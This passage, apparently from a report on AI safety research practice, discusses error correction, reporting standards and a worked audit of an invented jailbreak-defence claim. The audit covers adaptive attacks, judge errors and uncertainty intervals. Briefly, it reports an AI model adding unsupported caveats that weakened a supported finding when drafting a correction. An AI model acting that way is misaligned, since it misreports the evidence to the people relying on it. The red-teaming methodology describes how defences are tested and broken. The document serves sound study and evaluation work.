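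The label appeared in the prompt and made this test easy, so the result doesn't show that labelling training data would work. Gracia also couldn't show that the models' mistakes came from the datasets. One AI model did nearly all the reading and classification for the study, and Gracia co-founded the company that makes the measurement tool. The count of retracted papers is the most reliable result, because it rests mainly on matching titles and years, and 145 of 150 matches were correct when checked.

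### How AI researchers correct their papers

Knowing how many AI papers contain errors helps in judging how often errors are corrected. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the work.

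The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263 (83%). When they planted 90 mistakes in papers they had co-written, the checker found 60% of them, so it probably misses many real ones. They also told it to ignore choices about experimental design. A paper could therefore claim that its mitigation stops jailbreaks after testing it only against weak attacks, and not be flagged.

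AI researchers rarely withdraw papers from arXiv. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from the site up to September 2024, along with the reasons given. The withdrawal rate was 1.3% in machine learning and 1.5% in computer vision, compared with 8.0% in differential geometry. About 40% of withdrawals across arXiv were for critical errors. The mix of reasons looked similar in the largest subject areas, so authors have probably withdrawn about 0.5% of machine learning papers because of a critical error.

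Many of the potentially important mistakes found in 24% to 36% of papers call for a corrected formula, not a withdrawal, and authors can fix them by posting a new version on arXiv. The 0.5% therefore doesn't show that authors ignore nearly all of these mistakes. No published study appears to have counted how often machine learning authors post such corrections. Mathematicians may also withdraw more papers because a gap in a proof can invalidate a whole paper. A mitigation paper still contains accurate measurements after someone breaks the defence, so its authors have less reason to withdraw it.

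Withdrawal notices often don't clearly identify the error. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with the 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors and kept only the 1,225 whose notice clearly specified the error. A typical vague notice reads that the paper was withdrawn "due to some mistakes", so someone who has built on one theorem or experiment can't tell whether that part was wrong.

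Critics of a conference paper have few good places to publish. ICLR allows public comments on OpenReview, the site where it reviews papers, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see them and that they carry little weight. In their main example, one of the colleagues commented that a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviews, rejected the paper, but someone overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a prominent slot. This account comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who acknowledge that such stories usually have another side.

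Without official errata, important information can stay scattered across the internet. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from old comments on several sites. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for refutations, partly so that such findings are permanently recorded in one place.

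Authors can also quietly tone down an abstract. In a later version of the TAR abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues lowered the claimed resistance to fine-tuning from "thousands" of steps to "hundreds". They also replaced the conclusion that tamper-resistance "is a tractable problem" with "progress on tamper-resistance is possible".

The new wording is an improvement and may have been a response to the re-test, but the abstract still claims that adversaries "cannot remove" the safeguards. It doesn't mention the re-test or the change, so someone who cited the first version would have to compare the two to notice. This check covered only one abstract, so it can't show how often authors make such changes.

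### Labelling a mitigation that a later attack beats

A sound result can go out of date, as when a defence that stopped every attack known in 2024 fails against one invented in 2026. Retracting the 2024 paper that reported the defence would be wrong, because its authors made no error. Shepperd and Yousefi describe a retracted paper as one that researchers should no longer use as a credible reference. The 2024 paper is still a credible reference for how the defence did against the older attacks, and it can save other researchers from trying the same idea again.

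Retracting beaten defences would also give authors a reason to keep their code private and their claims vague, since that makes a defence harder to refute.

Other existing labels don't fit much better. An expression of concern warns that a paper may have serious problems, which this paper doesn't have. On arXiv, some authors withdraw a paper as "subsumed by another publication", but that label means they have moved its content into a later paper.

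"Superseded" would be more accurate, if the label gave the date and described the new attack. For example:

> **Superseded, March 2026.** The results in this paper hold for the attacks it tested in 2024. A later attack that needs only the same access to the model succeeds on 70% of requests.

With a label like this, nobody has to decide whether a defence is simply "broken". Booster protected one model well against a restricted attacker but failed against a full-strength one, so its label would name the stronger attacker.

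If the 2024 paper claimed that the defence stops jailbreaks in general, the authors should correct the abstract as well.

Some disputed results do follow from their assumptions. These need a different note, which should state the assumption and link to the later work. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues describe papers that predicted AI models would quickly get worse as they trained on the output of earlier models. Critics, including some of the same researchers, showed that the prediction depended on each model training only on its predecessor's output. With a more realistic mix of real and generated data, models got little or no worse.

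The label should appear next to the abstract, where people who read nothing else would see it. Authors can already do this on arXiv by posting a new version with the label in the abstract. They usually can't do the same for the conference's copy.

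## Reporting standards for safety claims

A label beside the abstract can narrow a claim after someone has beaten the defence, but several groups want researchers to narrow their claims before publication by stating what they tested, how they tested it and who can check it. Medicine has had reporting standards of this kind since 1996. They seem to help when editors enforce them, but just giving authors a checklist has done little.

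### What the proposals ask for

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory with any paper claiming that a frontier model is safe enough or that its mitigations are adequate. Authors would list each such claim separately and state its scope, the materials needed to check it, who may see those materials, and what remains uncertain.

In the scope statement, authors say which version of the model they tested, since the version on sale may differ from the laboratory version. They say whether they tested it offline or in real use, and which other parts of the system were running, such as filters or human reviewers. They also list known sources of error, such as a judge model's mistakes or the tested model recognising that it is being tested. A claim without this information counts as limited in scope, whatever else the authors disclose.

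How strong a claim can be then depends on who can see the evidence:

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone gets the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version needed to rerun the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Independent experts see the sensitive material in confidence, and the public gets a summary | A strong claim with qualifications |
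| Restricted | No outsider, even in confidence | Background only, not an argument that a mitigation is adequate or a release is safe |

A company that can't show its biological weapons tests even to a confidential panel could still mention that its staff ran the tests and found no serious failures, but it couldn't use that result to argue that its safeguards are good enough. A paper that depended on the result wouldn't qualify as an empirical safety paper.

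Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the inventory with an invented paper. Its title claims that refusal training reduces the help a model can give with weapons to below a critical threshold. But according to the scope statement, the researchers tested a version of the model with its refusals relaxed. A low score from that version would suggest that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, not that refusal training works. The inventory makes this mismatch easy to find, but the invented panel that reviews the paper doesn't include it among its three caveats.

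The plan would also not cover many mitigation papers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and to smaller models mainly when a paper concerns dangerous abilities or a broad release. It would probably not cover an ordinary jailbreak defence tested on a small open model.

Navaie's Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), published in July 2026, covers more research. Its eight principles are transparency, full reporting, claims in proportion to evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, red-teaming, uncertainty accounting and relevance to decisions. The code requires more when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an early idea only has to label conjectures, keep a short list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone who claims that a method reduces catastrophic failures also needs an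 independent replication or adversarial test. All eight principles apply in full to claims that companies or governments use to justify deployment.

Reviewers score a paper on each principle from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met), and choose the lower score when in doubt. A paper gets full marks for independent verification only if a separate team has replicated its results, outsiders have done structured red-teaming, or others have used a release package designed for hostile testing.

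Navaie tried this rubric on eight influential alignment papers, and a second person from the same project scored three of them. They gave the same score in 83% of the 24 shared cases, with a kappa of 0.79 when near misses counted as partial agreement. Navaie takes this as a sign that the rubric is usable but doesn't claim it proves the rubric reliable.

Even that agreement may overstate how well the rubric separates good papers from bad ones, because two people could agree on much of the grid without being able to tell one paper from another. Four of the eight principles got the same average score in every research area. Full reporting and uncertainty accounting each averaged 0, while proportionate claims and relevance to decisions each averaged 1.

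Navaie also slightly overstates the results. Navaie describes independent verification as "near zero across all groups" in the text, but the average scores in the table are 1 out of 2 for papers on interpretability and robustness and 0.75 for those on learning from human preferences. The eighth principle is also inconsistent. One table describes it as habits that expose bias, while the rubric scores whether authors explain what their claim means for decisions. A venue would have to choose between these definitions before scoring papers.

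*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for companies' own reports. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat the test is relevant to, how its designers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, a comparison with people, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The company's report has to contain the information itself, so a number that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark doesn't count.

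STREAM covers tests of dangerous abilities, not mitigations, though one criterion is whether the report states which safeguards were active during the test. It also scores only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could satisfy it with a badly flawed test, as long as outsiders can see the flaws.

Readers may also need to know about the people who ran the test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators report their expertise and background, their access and resources, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also describe what they tested and how, and explain their assumptions. With such a card, readers would have known much more about the four unnamed firms that looked for jailbreaks in OpenAI's Astra.

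| Standard | Who completes it | What it requires | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim inventory | Authors of NeurIPS papers with frontier safety claims | Each claim's scope, evidence, uncertainty and disclosure tier | Conference reviewers, plus a confidential panel for sensitive evidence |
| ECAISA | Safety and alignment researchers | Up to eight practices, depending on the stakes | Venues, funders or laboratories, with random audits |
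| STREAM | AI companies and the evaluators they hire | Up to 23 details about each chemical or biological test | Outside readers with the rubric, plus an independent body for hazardous details |
| Audit card | Whoever evaluates the model | The evaluator's identity, access, selection and pay, along with scope, methods and review | No designated checker |

### What companies' reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's developers, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that at least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight.

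Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports. Counting partial credit, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a description of what result would have overturned its conclusions. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure compliance.

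The o3 report suggests why details as small as the answer format matter. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when asked to pick a single right answer. When the test's designers later required models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hid nothing, because it had stated which format it used and the designers hadn't yet published the harder version as their recommended method. But a reader who didn't know that the easier format might no longer separate strong models would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

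Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.15 for describing their methods, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports covered selection and pay at all, and reports from METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which evaluate other organisations' models, were among those that didn't. This would be easy to fix, because the scores measure only disclosure. An evaluator who had no outside review could get full marks by stating this and explaining why.

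### What reporting guidelines did for medical trials

The best-known reporting guideline in medicine is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Its 2010 version has a 25-item checklist and a flow chart that follows patients from recruitment to analysis. One item covers how researchers kept the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, since someone who knew could steer sicker patients into one group. In a sample of trial reports from December 2006, ten years after the first version of CONSORT, 75% still left this out (cited in Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*).

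Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, and their reports were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would get. But only five of the differences were statistically significant, and none of the evaluations was randomised, so the differences may arise because better journals attract better reports and are also more likely to endorse guidelines. Three of the review's five authors had led the development of CONSORT.

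Enforcing a reporting standard seems to improve reporting more than just endorsing it. After the CONSORT guideline for abstracts came out in 2008, *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* adopted policies to enforce it. Researchers checked 955 abstracts from these and three other leading journals for nine items that abstracts often omitted. In the two enforcing journals, the average number of items reported per abstract rose immediately by 1.5. After 23 months it was 5.4, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. There was no such gain in the *BMJ*, which only mentioned the guideline in its instructions to authors, or in the two journals that didn't mention it.

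*Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) found a smaller improvement in that field. The average completeness score rose from 38.4% in 2005–2007 to 45.4% in 2012–2014. Scores rose whether or not a journal endorsed the guideline, so endorsement can't explain much of the improvement.

Randomised experiments on gentler methods have been disappointing. Hopewell and colleagues gave half the authors in their trial a checklist tailored to their type of study when a journal asked them for revisions. Other researchers emailed peer reviewers a reminder to check ten important items. Neither clearly improved the share of items that authors reported adequately:

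| Intervention | With it | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored checklist for authors | 51% | 47% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial reports | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial protocols | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

These intervals leave room for a modest benefit, but Hopewell and colleagues' interval rules out a gain of 15 points, which they had designed their trial to detect. Authors also misused the tool, simple as it was. The researchers had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts that authors registered, mostly because the study wasn't a randomised trial. In more than a fifth of the rest, the authors picked the wrong version of the checklist or missed one they needed.

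A checklist at the revision stage may come too late. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* by building the guidance into templates that authors could use while writing. They found no reliable evidence that the templates helped.

The reminders led reviewers to ask for more of the missing information, but much of this effect then disappeared. Journals rejected many of the papers, and in the ones they published, authors had fixed only about 55% of the problems reviewers raised. Editors would presumably have got a better result by refusing to publish until authors fixed those problems.

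Fuller reporting doesn't guarantee a fair conclusion either. Duran, Boutron and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials revealed inadequate reporting*, examined trials published between 2021 and 2023. Of the 101 trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant, 55% had spin in the written abstract. The 2010 study of older trials found spin in 58% of abstract conclusions. The two samples came from different journals, so they can't show a trend, but spin was still common more than a decade after the guideline for abstracts.

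In machine learning, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the conferences ICML, ICLR and ACL later adopted it. This shows that conferences can run a checklist for thousands of papers, but not that authors answer accurately or that reviewers act on bad answers. In medicine, much of the benefit of checklists was lost when reviewers failed to act on bad answers.

Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers gives a rough idea of current practice. Only one paper met the study's standard for transparency, though nine discussed their limitations properly. One person coded all ten papers, and Navaie chose them to represent areas of alignment research, not to test compliance with a conference's rules.

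### Fixing the claim before the test

Reporting guidelines tell authors what to write once they know their results. Trial registration has investigators name a main outcome before that point, but it doesn't make them keep to it. Most of the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had changed outcomes without telling readers. Outsiders could catch these changes only by comparing the published reports with the trials' original plans.

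In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods and accepts the study before anyone knows the results. Authors then have less to gain from spin, because a disappointing result can't prevent publication. This could be especially useful for re-tests of mitigations, since the journal would have to commit to publishing before knowing whether the re-test had broken a famous defence or found that it works as claimed.

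Registering a mitigation test takes some care, because a fixed list of prompts would make it a static test. Researchers can instead fix the claim, the attacker, the testing budget and the result that would count as failure, and leave the attacks themselves open. For the invented refusal training described earlier, a plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the researchers commit to |
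|---|---|
| Claim | On one named 8B model, attackers succeed on no more than 10 of 50 harmful requests |
| Attacker | Knows how the method works, but can only send text and read the replies |
| Budget | Up to 100 attempts per request, by testers who didn't develop the method |
| Failure | Attackers succeed on 11 or more requests, or refusals of harmless requests rise by more than five percentage points |
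| Left open | The wording of the attacks, the order in which testers try them, and any software they use to search for new ones |

The testers could change their approach after every reply without breaking the plan. They could use an attack invented after registration, provided it needed no more access or attempts than the plan allows. The plan should also name the judge and require the testers to use all their attempts on each request unless they succeed sooner. Otherwise, they could give up early and report a strong defence.

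The hypothetical method would have failed both criteria, with 23 successful attacks and an 11-point rise in refusals of harmless requests. Calling it "robust to jailbreaks" would have contradicted its developers' plan.

AI researchers could cheat at registration more easily than medical researchers. Medical researchers can't easily enrol hundreds of patients in secret before registering a trial, but a developer can run a jailbreak test privately in an afternoon, see the result and then register a test that the method is sure to pass. This would be much harder if outside testers started after the registration date and used harmful requests that the developer hadn't seen. Registration can't stop a developer from choosing a weak attacker or a tiny budget, but readers would at least see the choice.

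STREAM already includes part of this idea. Under it, companies should say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a company that registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. They also want companies to state what would prove their overall conclusions wrong. None of the three reports Reed and colleagues examined had done this.

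### Box-ticking, burden and hazardous detail

People can satisfy a checklist's wording while ignoring its purpose. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as how a company developed a test, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Specific questions are harder to answer with empty prose, but they don't make anyone think about the answer. For example, one claim in Vishwarupe and colleagues' fictional paper is that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. The claim would pass their checklist question about uncertainty because it has a confidence interval, even though the rate went up.

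Navaie proposes that venues inspect the data and code of a random sample of papers after acceptance, and that a lottery choose some high-stakes claims for independent testing. Authors couldn't predict which claims would be tested, so they would have a reason to get all of them right. Given the experience in medicine, a short checklist with random checks is probably a better use of effort than a long one without them.

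Small teams may struggle to do all this. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that authors would need minutes to decide whether the rules apply, and that a full inventory could take several hours. McCaslin and colleagues say that companies can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences. These estimates come from the people proposing the standards, but they are plausible for teams describing work they have just done. A small team that tests an open model can usually publish everything, which avoids the confidential review.

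Independent hostile testing costs far more than paperwork, and none of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited any. Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for it. A laboratory that pays for hostile tests of its own work also falls behind rivals that don't. A conference could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same evidence from everyone.

The most serious objection is that some evidence is dangerous to publish, so the proposals let researchers withhold some material from the public. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors withhold it from everyone, but those authors could then use the claim that depends on it only as background. Under STREAM, a company can leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement. Navaie would have a named committee record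 who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether partial release would be safe, and when to reconsider. A public log would show that something had been withheld, so that researchers couldn't use danger as a permanent excuse for not publishing.

Reviewers for the confidential reviews will be hard to find. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a panel to spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper, and would start with at most five papers per conference. They acknowledge that few people are qualified and that many of them have ties to the companies. Their rules would also exclude anyone who had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years, which makes the panel more independent but shrinks the pool further.

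A conference also has power only over the papers it publishes. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the scientific legitimacy of peer review, which is a good answer for research papers. But OpenAI stated in its own documents that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and no conference could have made it narrow that claim. For documents like these, the pressure would have to come from regulators or customers. Navaie suggests writing the requirements into procurement rules, so that a company would need to meet them to win a contract.

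## How to audit one mitigation claim, step by step

Until conferences, regulators or customers demand better reporting, readers have to check mitigation claims themselves. They can do much of this with only the paper, but some of the most important checks require the model or its saved answers.

The example in this section is invented. Researchers train a chat model with seven billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They send it 200 published jailbreak prompts, once each, before and after the training. A judge model marks 40 of the untreated model's answers as harmful and 2 of the treated model's. The abstract reads:

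> Our training method makes language models safe against jailbreaks. It cuts harmful answers by 95% with no loss of usefulness.

An audit of this abstract would have these steps:

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Copy out the claim | The paper |
| State its scope | The paper |
| Match it to a table or figure | The paper |
| Check the attacker | The paper |
| Check the baseline | The paper, and often the code or logs |
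| Check the judge | Saved answers from both models, or access to both |
| Check the cost in usefulness | The paper, or access to both models if the authors didn't measure it |
| Compute the uncertainty | The counts in the paper |
| Look for independent tests | A literature search, or access to both models if nobody has run one |
| Trace how later documents word the claim | Those documents |
| Write the strongest sentence the evidence allows | The results of all the other steps |

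### Pin down the claim

Start by copying the claim word for word, and split it up if it contains several. This abstract makes three claims: that language models become safe against jailbreaks, that harmful answers fall by 95%, and that the model stays as useful as before. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true when another is false. (Authors would do this part themselves under the claim inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.)

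Then use the methods section to record the scope of the test: which model the researchers tested, which harmful requests they used, what the attacker could do and how many attempts each request got. In this case, they tested one small model on 200 public prompts, with one attempt each. If the paper leaves out any of these details, record the gap instead of guessing.

The next step is to find the numbers behind each claim. The 95% comes from the counts of 40 and 2, since 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. The results don't support the plural "language models", because the researchers tested only one model, and no table could show that a model is "safe" in general.

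It also helps to write down the absolute rates. Harmful answers fell from 20% to 1%, a drop of 19 percentage points. A fall from 2% to 0.1% would also be a 95% reduction, but it would prevent far fewer harmful answers.

### Check how the researchers ran the test

This static test simulates an attacker who copies a prompt from the internet, tries it once and stops. Supporting the abstract's claim about jailbreaks in general requires an adaptive test.

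Check that the baseline, the untreated model, got the same prompts, number of attempts, settings and judge as the treated one. If the paper doesn't make this clear, look in the code or ask the authors for their logs. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that you usually can't repair an unfair comparison afterwards unless the researchers logged the experiment in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't enough. Reading some of the prompts can also show whether answering them would do harm.

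The judge's verdicts need to be compared with a person's on answers from both the treated and untreated models, because the judge's error rate can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often marked a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, separately for each model. The result is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. In Fiedler's biology example, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

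If the answers from the invented paper are public, the simplest check is to read them all. The judge passed 198 of the treated model's answers as harmless. Reading a random 50 of these and finding nothing harmful would be reassuring, but there could still be about ten harmful answers among the other 148. The true count would then be 12 instead of 2, and the reduction would be 70% instead of 95%, assuming the count of 40 is right.

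Adding more judge models is a poor substitute for reading the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The study didn't test models with special defences, and it warns that some defences make a model produce gibberish, which may be even harder to judge.

Human labellers also need a written rule for what counts as harmful. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Another team might count only instructions that would work. Either rule can be reasonable, but researchers have to apply the same one to both models and state which they used.

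Suppose the invented paper supports its claim that the model stayed useful with a general exam score of 68% before training and 67% after. This suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge. But an exam contains few questions that a cautious model would refuse, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model now turns away a nurse asking about overdoses. To find out, the authors would have needed to test harmless requests that look like harmful ones, and they didn't.

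### Compute the uncertainty

Two harmful answers in 200 is a small count, so luck matters a lot. The usual textbook interval works badly here, running from −0.4% to 2.4%, and a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.01 and n = 200, the interval is about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the treated model's true failure rate on prompts like these could be more than three times the observed 1%. For the untreated model, the interval is 15% to 26%.

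The 95% reduction is also uncertain. The standard formula for a ratio of two rates gives an interval of roughly 80% to 99%. The method almost certainly helped on these prompts, but it could have prevented anywhere from four in five harmful answers to nearly all of them.

These intervals are valid only if the 200 prompts are independent. If the set is ten jailbreaks with 20 small variations each, the real uncertainty is much larger.

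### Look beyond the paper

The next step is to search for tests by people who didn't develop the method. In the invented case, another team downloads both models and runs a harder test with 200 harmful requests. Their testers know how the training works and get up to 20 attempts at each request, but they can only send text. People score the answers by hand, using the same rule for both models:

| Test | Untreated model | Treated model | Reduction (95% interval) |
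|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts, one attempt, judge model | 40 of 200 (20%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 95% (80% to 99%) |
| Adaptive attack, up to 20 attempts, scored by hand | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 75% (65% to 82%) |

The harder test gives a smaller percentage reduction and leaves a 15% failure rate, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 21%. But the method prevented more successful attacks by the stronger attacker, 90 out of 200 compared with 38 in the original test. An auditor who reported only the drop from 95% to 75% would make the method sound less useful than it is.

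The two tests used different attacks, numbers of attempts and scoring, so comparing them can't show which difference raised the treated model's failure rate from 1% to 15%. Scoring the original 200 answers by hand would at least show whether the first judge missed failures.

Often nobody has run an independent test, so the auditor has to run one and needs access to the models. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to check what had been released with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For 33% of the papers, the code, data and model weights were all available. Another 44% lacked the weights, so a tester would have to retrain the model, and 13% lacked the code.

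An auditor can send prompts to a model that a company offers only through its own service, but the company may suspend the auditor's account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded such models because of frequent account suspensions. The auditor should therefore ask the company for permission first.

To find out how other people now word the claim, look up the papers, company reports and policy documents that cite the method. Check which details they have dropped and which version of the paper they cite.

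Suppose a survey describes the invented method as "blocking 95% of jailbreaks". This is wrong even for the original test, where the untreated model already resisted 80% of the prompts and the treated one resisted 99%. The 95% is the relative drop in harmful answers, from 20% of prompts to 1%. The corrected claim should give the rates before and after training, which are harder to misread.

### Write the strongest sentence the evidence allows

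If the harder test didn't exist, the strongest claim would be that the method cut harmful answers to 200 published jailbreak prompts from 40 to 2 on one model, with one attempt per prompt. With the harder test, the corrected claim is:

> On one 7B model, the method cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded within 20 attempts from 60% to 15%. The attackers knew the method but could only send text. With 200 published jailbreak prompts, tried once each, harmful answers fell from 20% to 1%. The model's general exam score barely changed, but nobody has measured how often it refuses harmless requests.

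The correction shouldn't say that the method "may" reduce harmful answers, because a fall from 120 to 30 is far too large to be luck.

Auditors who use an AI model to draft the correction should watch for needless hedging. In one case that Liao and colleagues describe, a paper's own readability scores confirmed that one group of summaries simplified the science more than the others. GPT-6 Astra replaced this finding with a statement that authorship and length alone didn't establish how much the summaries had simplified. The model added far more unsupported caveats when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted than when asked only to polish the writing, and it added even more when asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review.

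The original and corrected claims support different decisions:

| Decision | Original claim, if it were true | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fund more research on the method | Yes | Yes |
| Add the method to a chatbot that has other safeguards | Yes | Yes, after testing harmless requests |
| Rely on it alone to keep weapons information from a determined user | Yes | No, because 15% of requests succeeded |
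| Let anyone download a model with dangerous knowledge | Perhaps, if "jailbreaks" includes retraining the model | No, because nobody tested retraining |

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on the harm. A company might accept it for insulting jokes if the method is cheap and refuses few harmless requests, but it shouldn't accept it for instructions on growing a pathogen. The number of attempts also matters. A company that runs the chatbot itself could suspend accounts after a few blocked requests, which would give many attackers fewer than 20 tries. It couldn't do this with a model that people run on their own computers.

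### Tools that read the text

Some AI tools can compare a claim with the rest of the paper. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Eight AI models picked out the evidence for each claim and scored how far the claim went beyond it, from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models also scored each claim with access to the paper's peer reviews, which made them slightly stricter on average.

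Krippendorff's alpha between these scores and human ratings was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but the human ratings came from only two people, who each rated 30 claims. James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best one reached a concordance of 0.578 with the AI models' average scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. That result measures agreement with other AI models, so it doesn't show how well the tool matches human judgement.

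The tool responds to wording. James and colleagues wrote several versions of one claim and kept the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, while a more modest version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. They recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting the paper.

Researchers have also used language models to look for spin in medical abstracts. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-o1 could tell if each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. It was right 92% of the time when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when given the title and full abstract. These figures measure how accurately it identified whether trials had met their main goals, not how well it detected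 spin.

To find possible spin, the researchers looked for trials that the model classified as successful from the conclusions but unsuccessful from the whole abstract. They found ten, eight of which had suspicious features, such as conclusions that left out the main result. The other two were false alarms, in which the conclusions correctly named the better treatment but the model misidentified it as the new one.

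*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 Turbo detects spin. The model scored 60 abstracts with known answers four times each and was right 95.8% of the time. It caught all of the spin but wrongly flagged about 9% of the abstracts without any. It then flagged 296 of 663 psychiatry abstracts (44.6%). If its false-alarm rate was the same there, the corrected figure would be about 39%. But the test abstracts came from the SPIIN trial of cancer research, so the error rate in psychiatry could differ.

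People don't agree perfectly on spin either: two human coders had a kappa of 0.67 in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*. The high accuracy in Perlis's study is probably partly due to the test abstracts, because researchers had written half of them to contain no spin.

Koechli and colleagues included only trials with two groups and one main outcome, so their method wouldn't transfer directly to mitigation papers. An auditor could run a similar check by asking an AI model for the success rate of the strongest attack, first from the abstract alone and then from the full paper. If the answers differed, the auditor could find out why.

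### Why reading the text isn't enough

A text-only tool would probably flag the word "safe" in the invented abstract, and it might also flag the lack of an adaptive test. But it would find that the 95% matches the results exactly. The 30 successful attacks from the harder test aren't in the paper, so neither a person nor an AI model could find them by reading it. Nor could they find harmful answers that the judge missed, unless the authors published the answers.

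A text-only check may miss that an experiment never took place. *BadScientist* (2025) gave AI reviewers fabricated papers, and the reviewers recommended accepting many of them, often after raising integrity concerns. It also tested whether three OpenAI models could detect the fabrications. The best result was 67% accuracy, with 45% of genuine papers wrongly flagged. The other results were between 45% and 57%, and guessing would give 50%. These models are now old, and newer ones may detect more inconsistencies, but a consistent set of invented numbers would still look the same as a real one.

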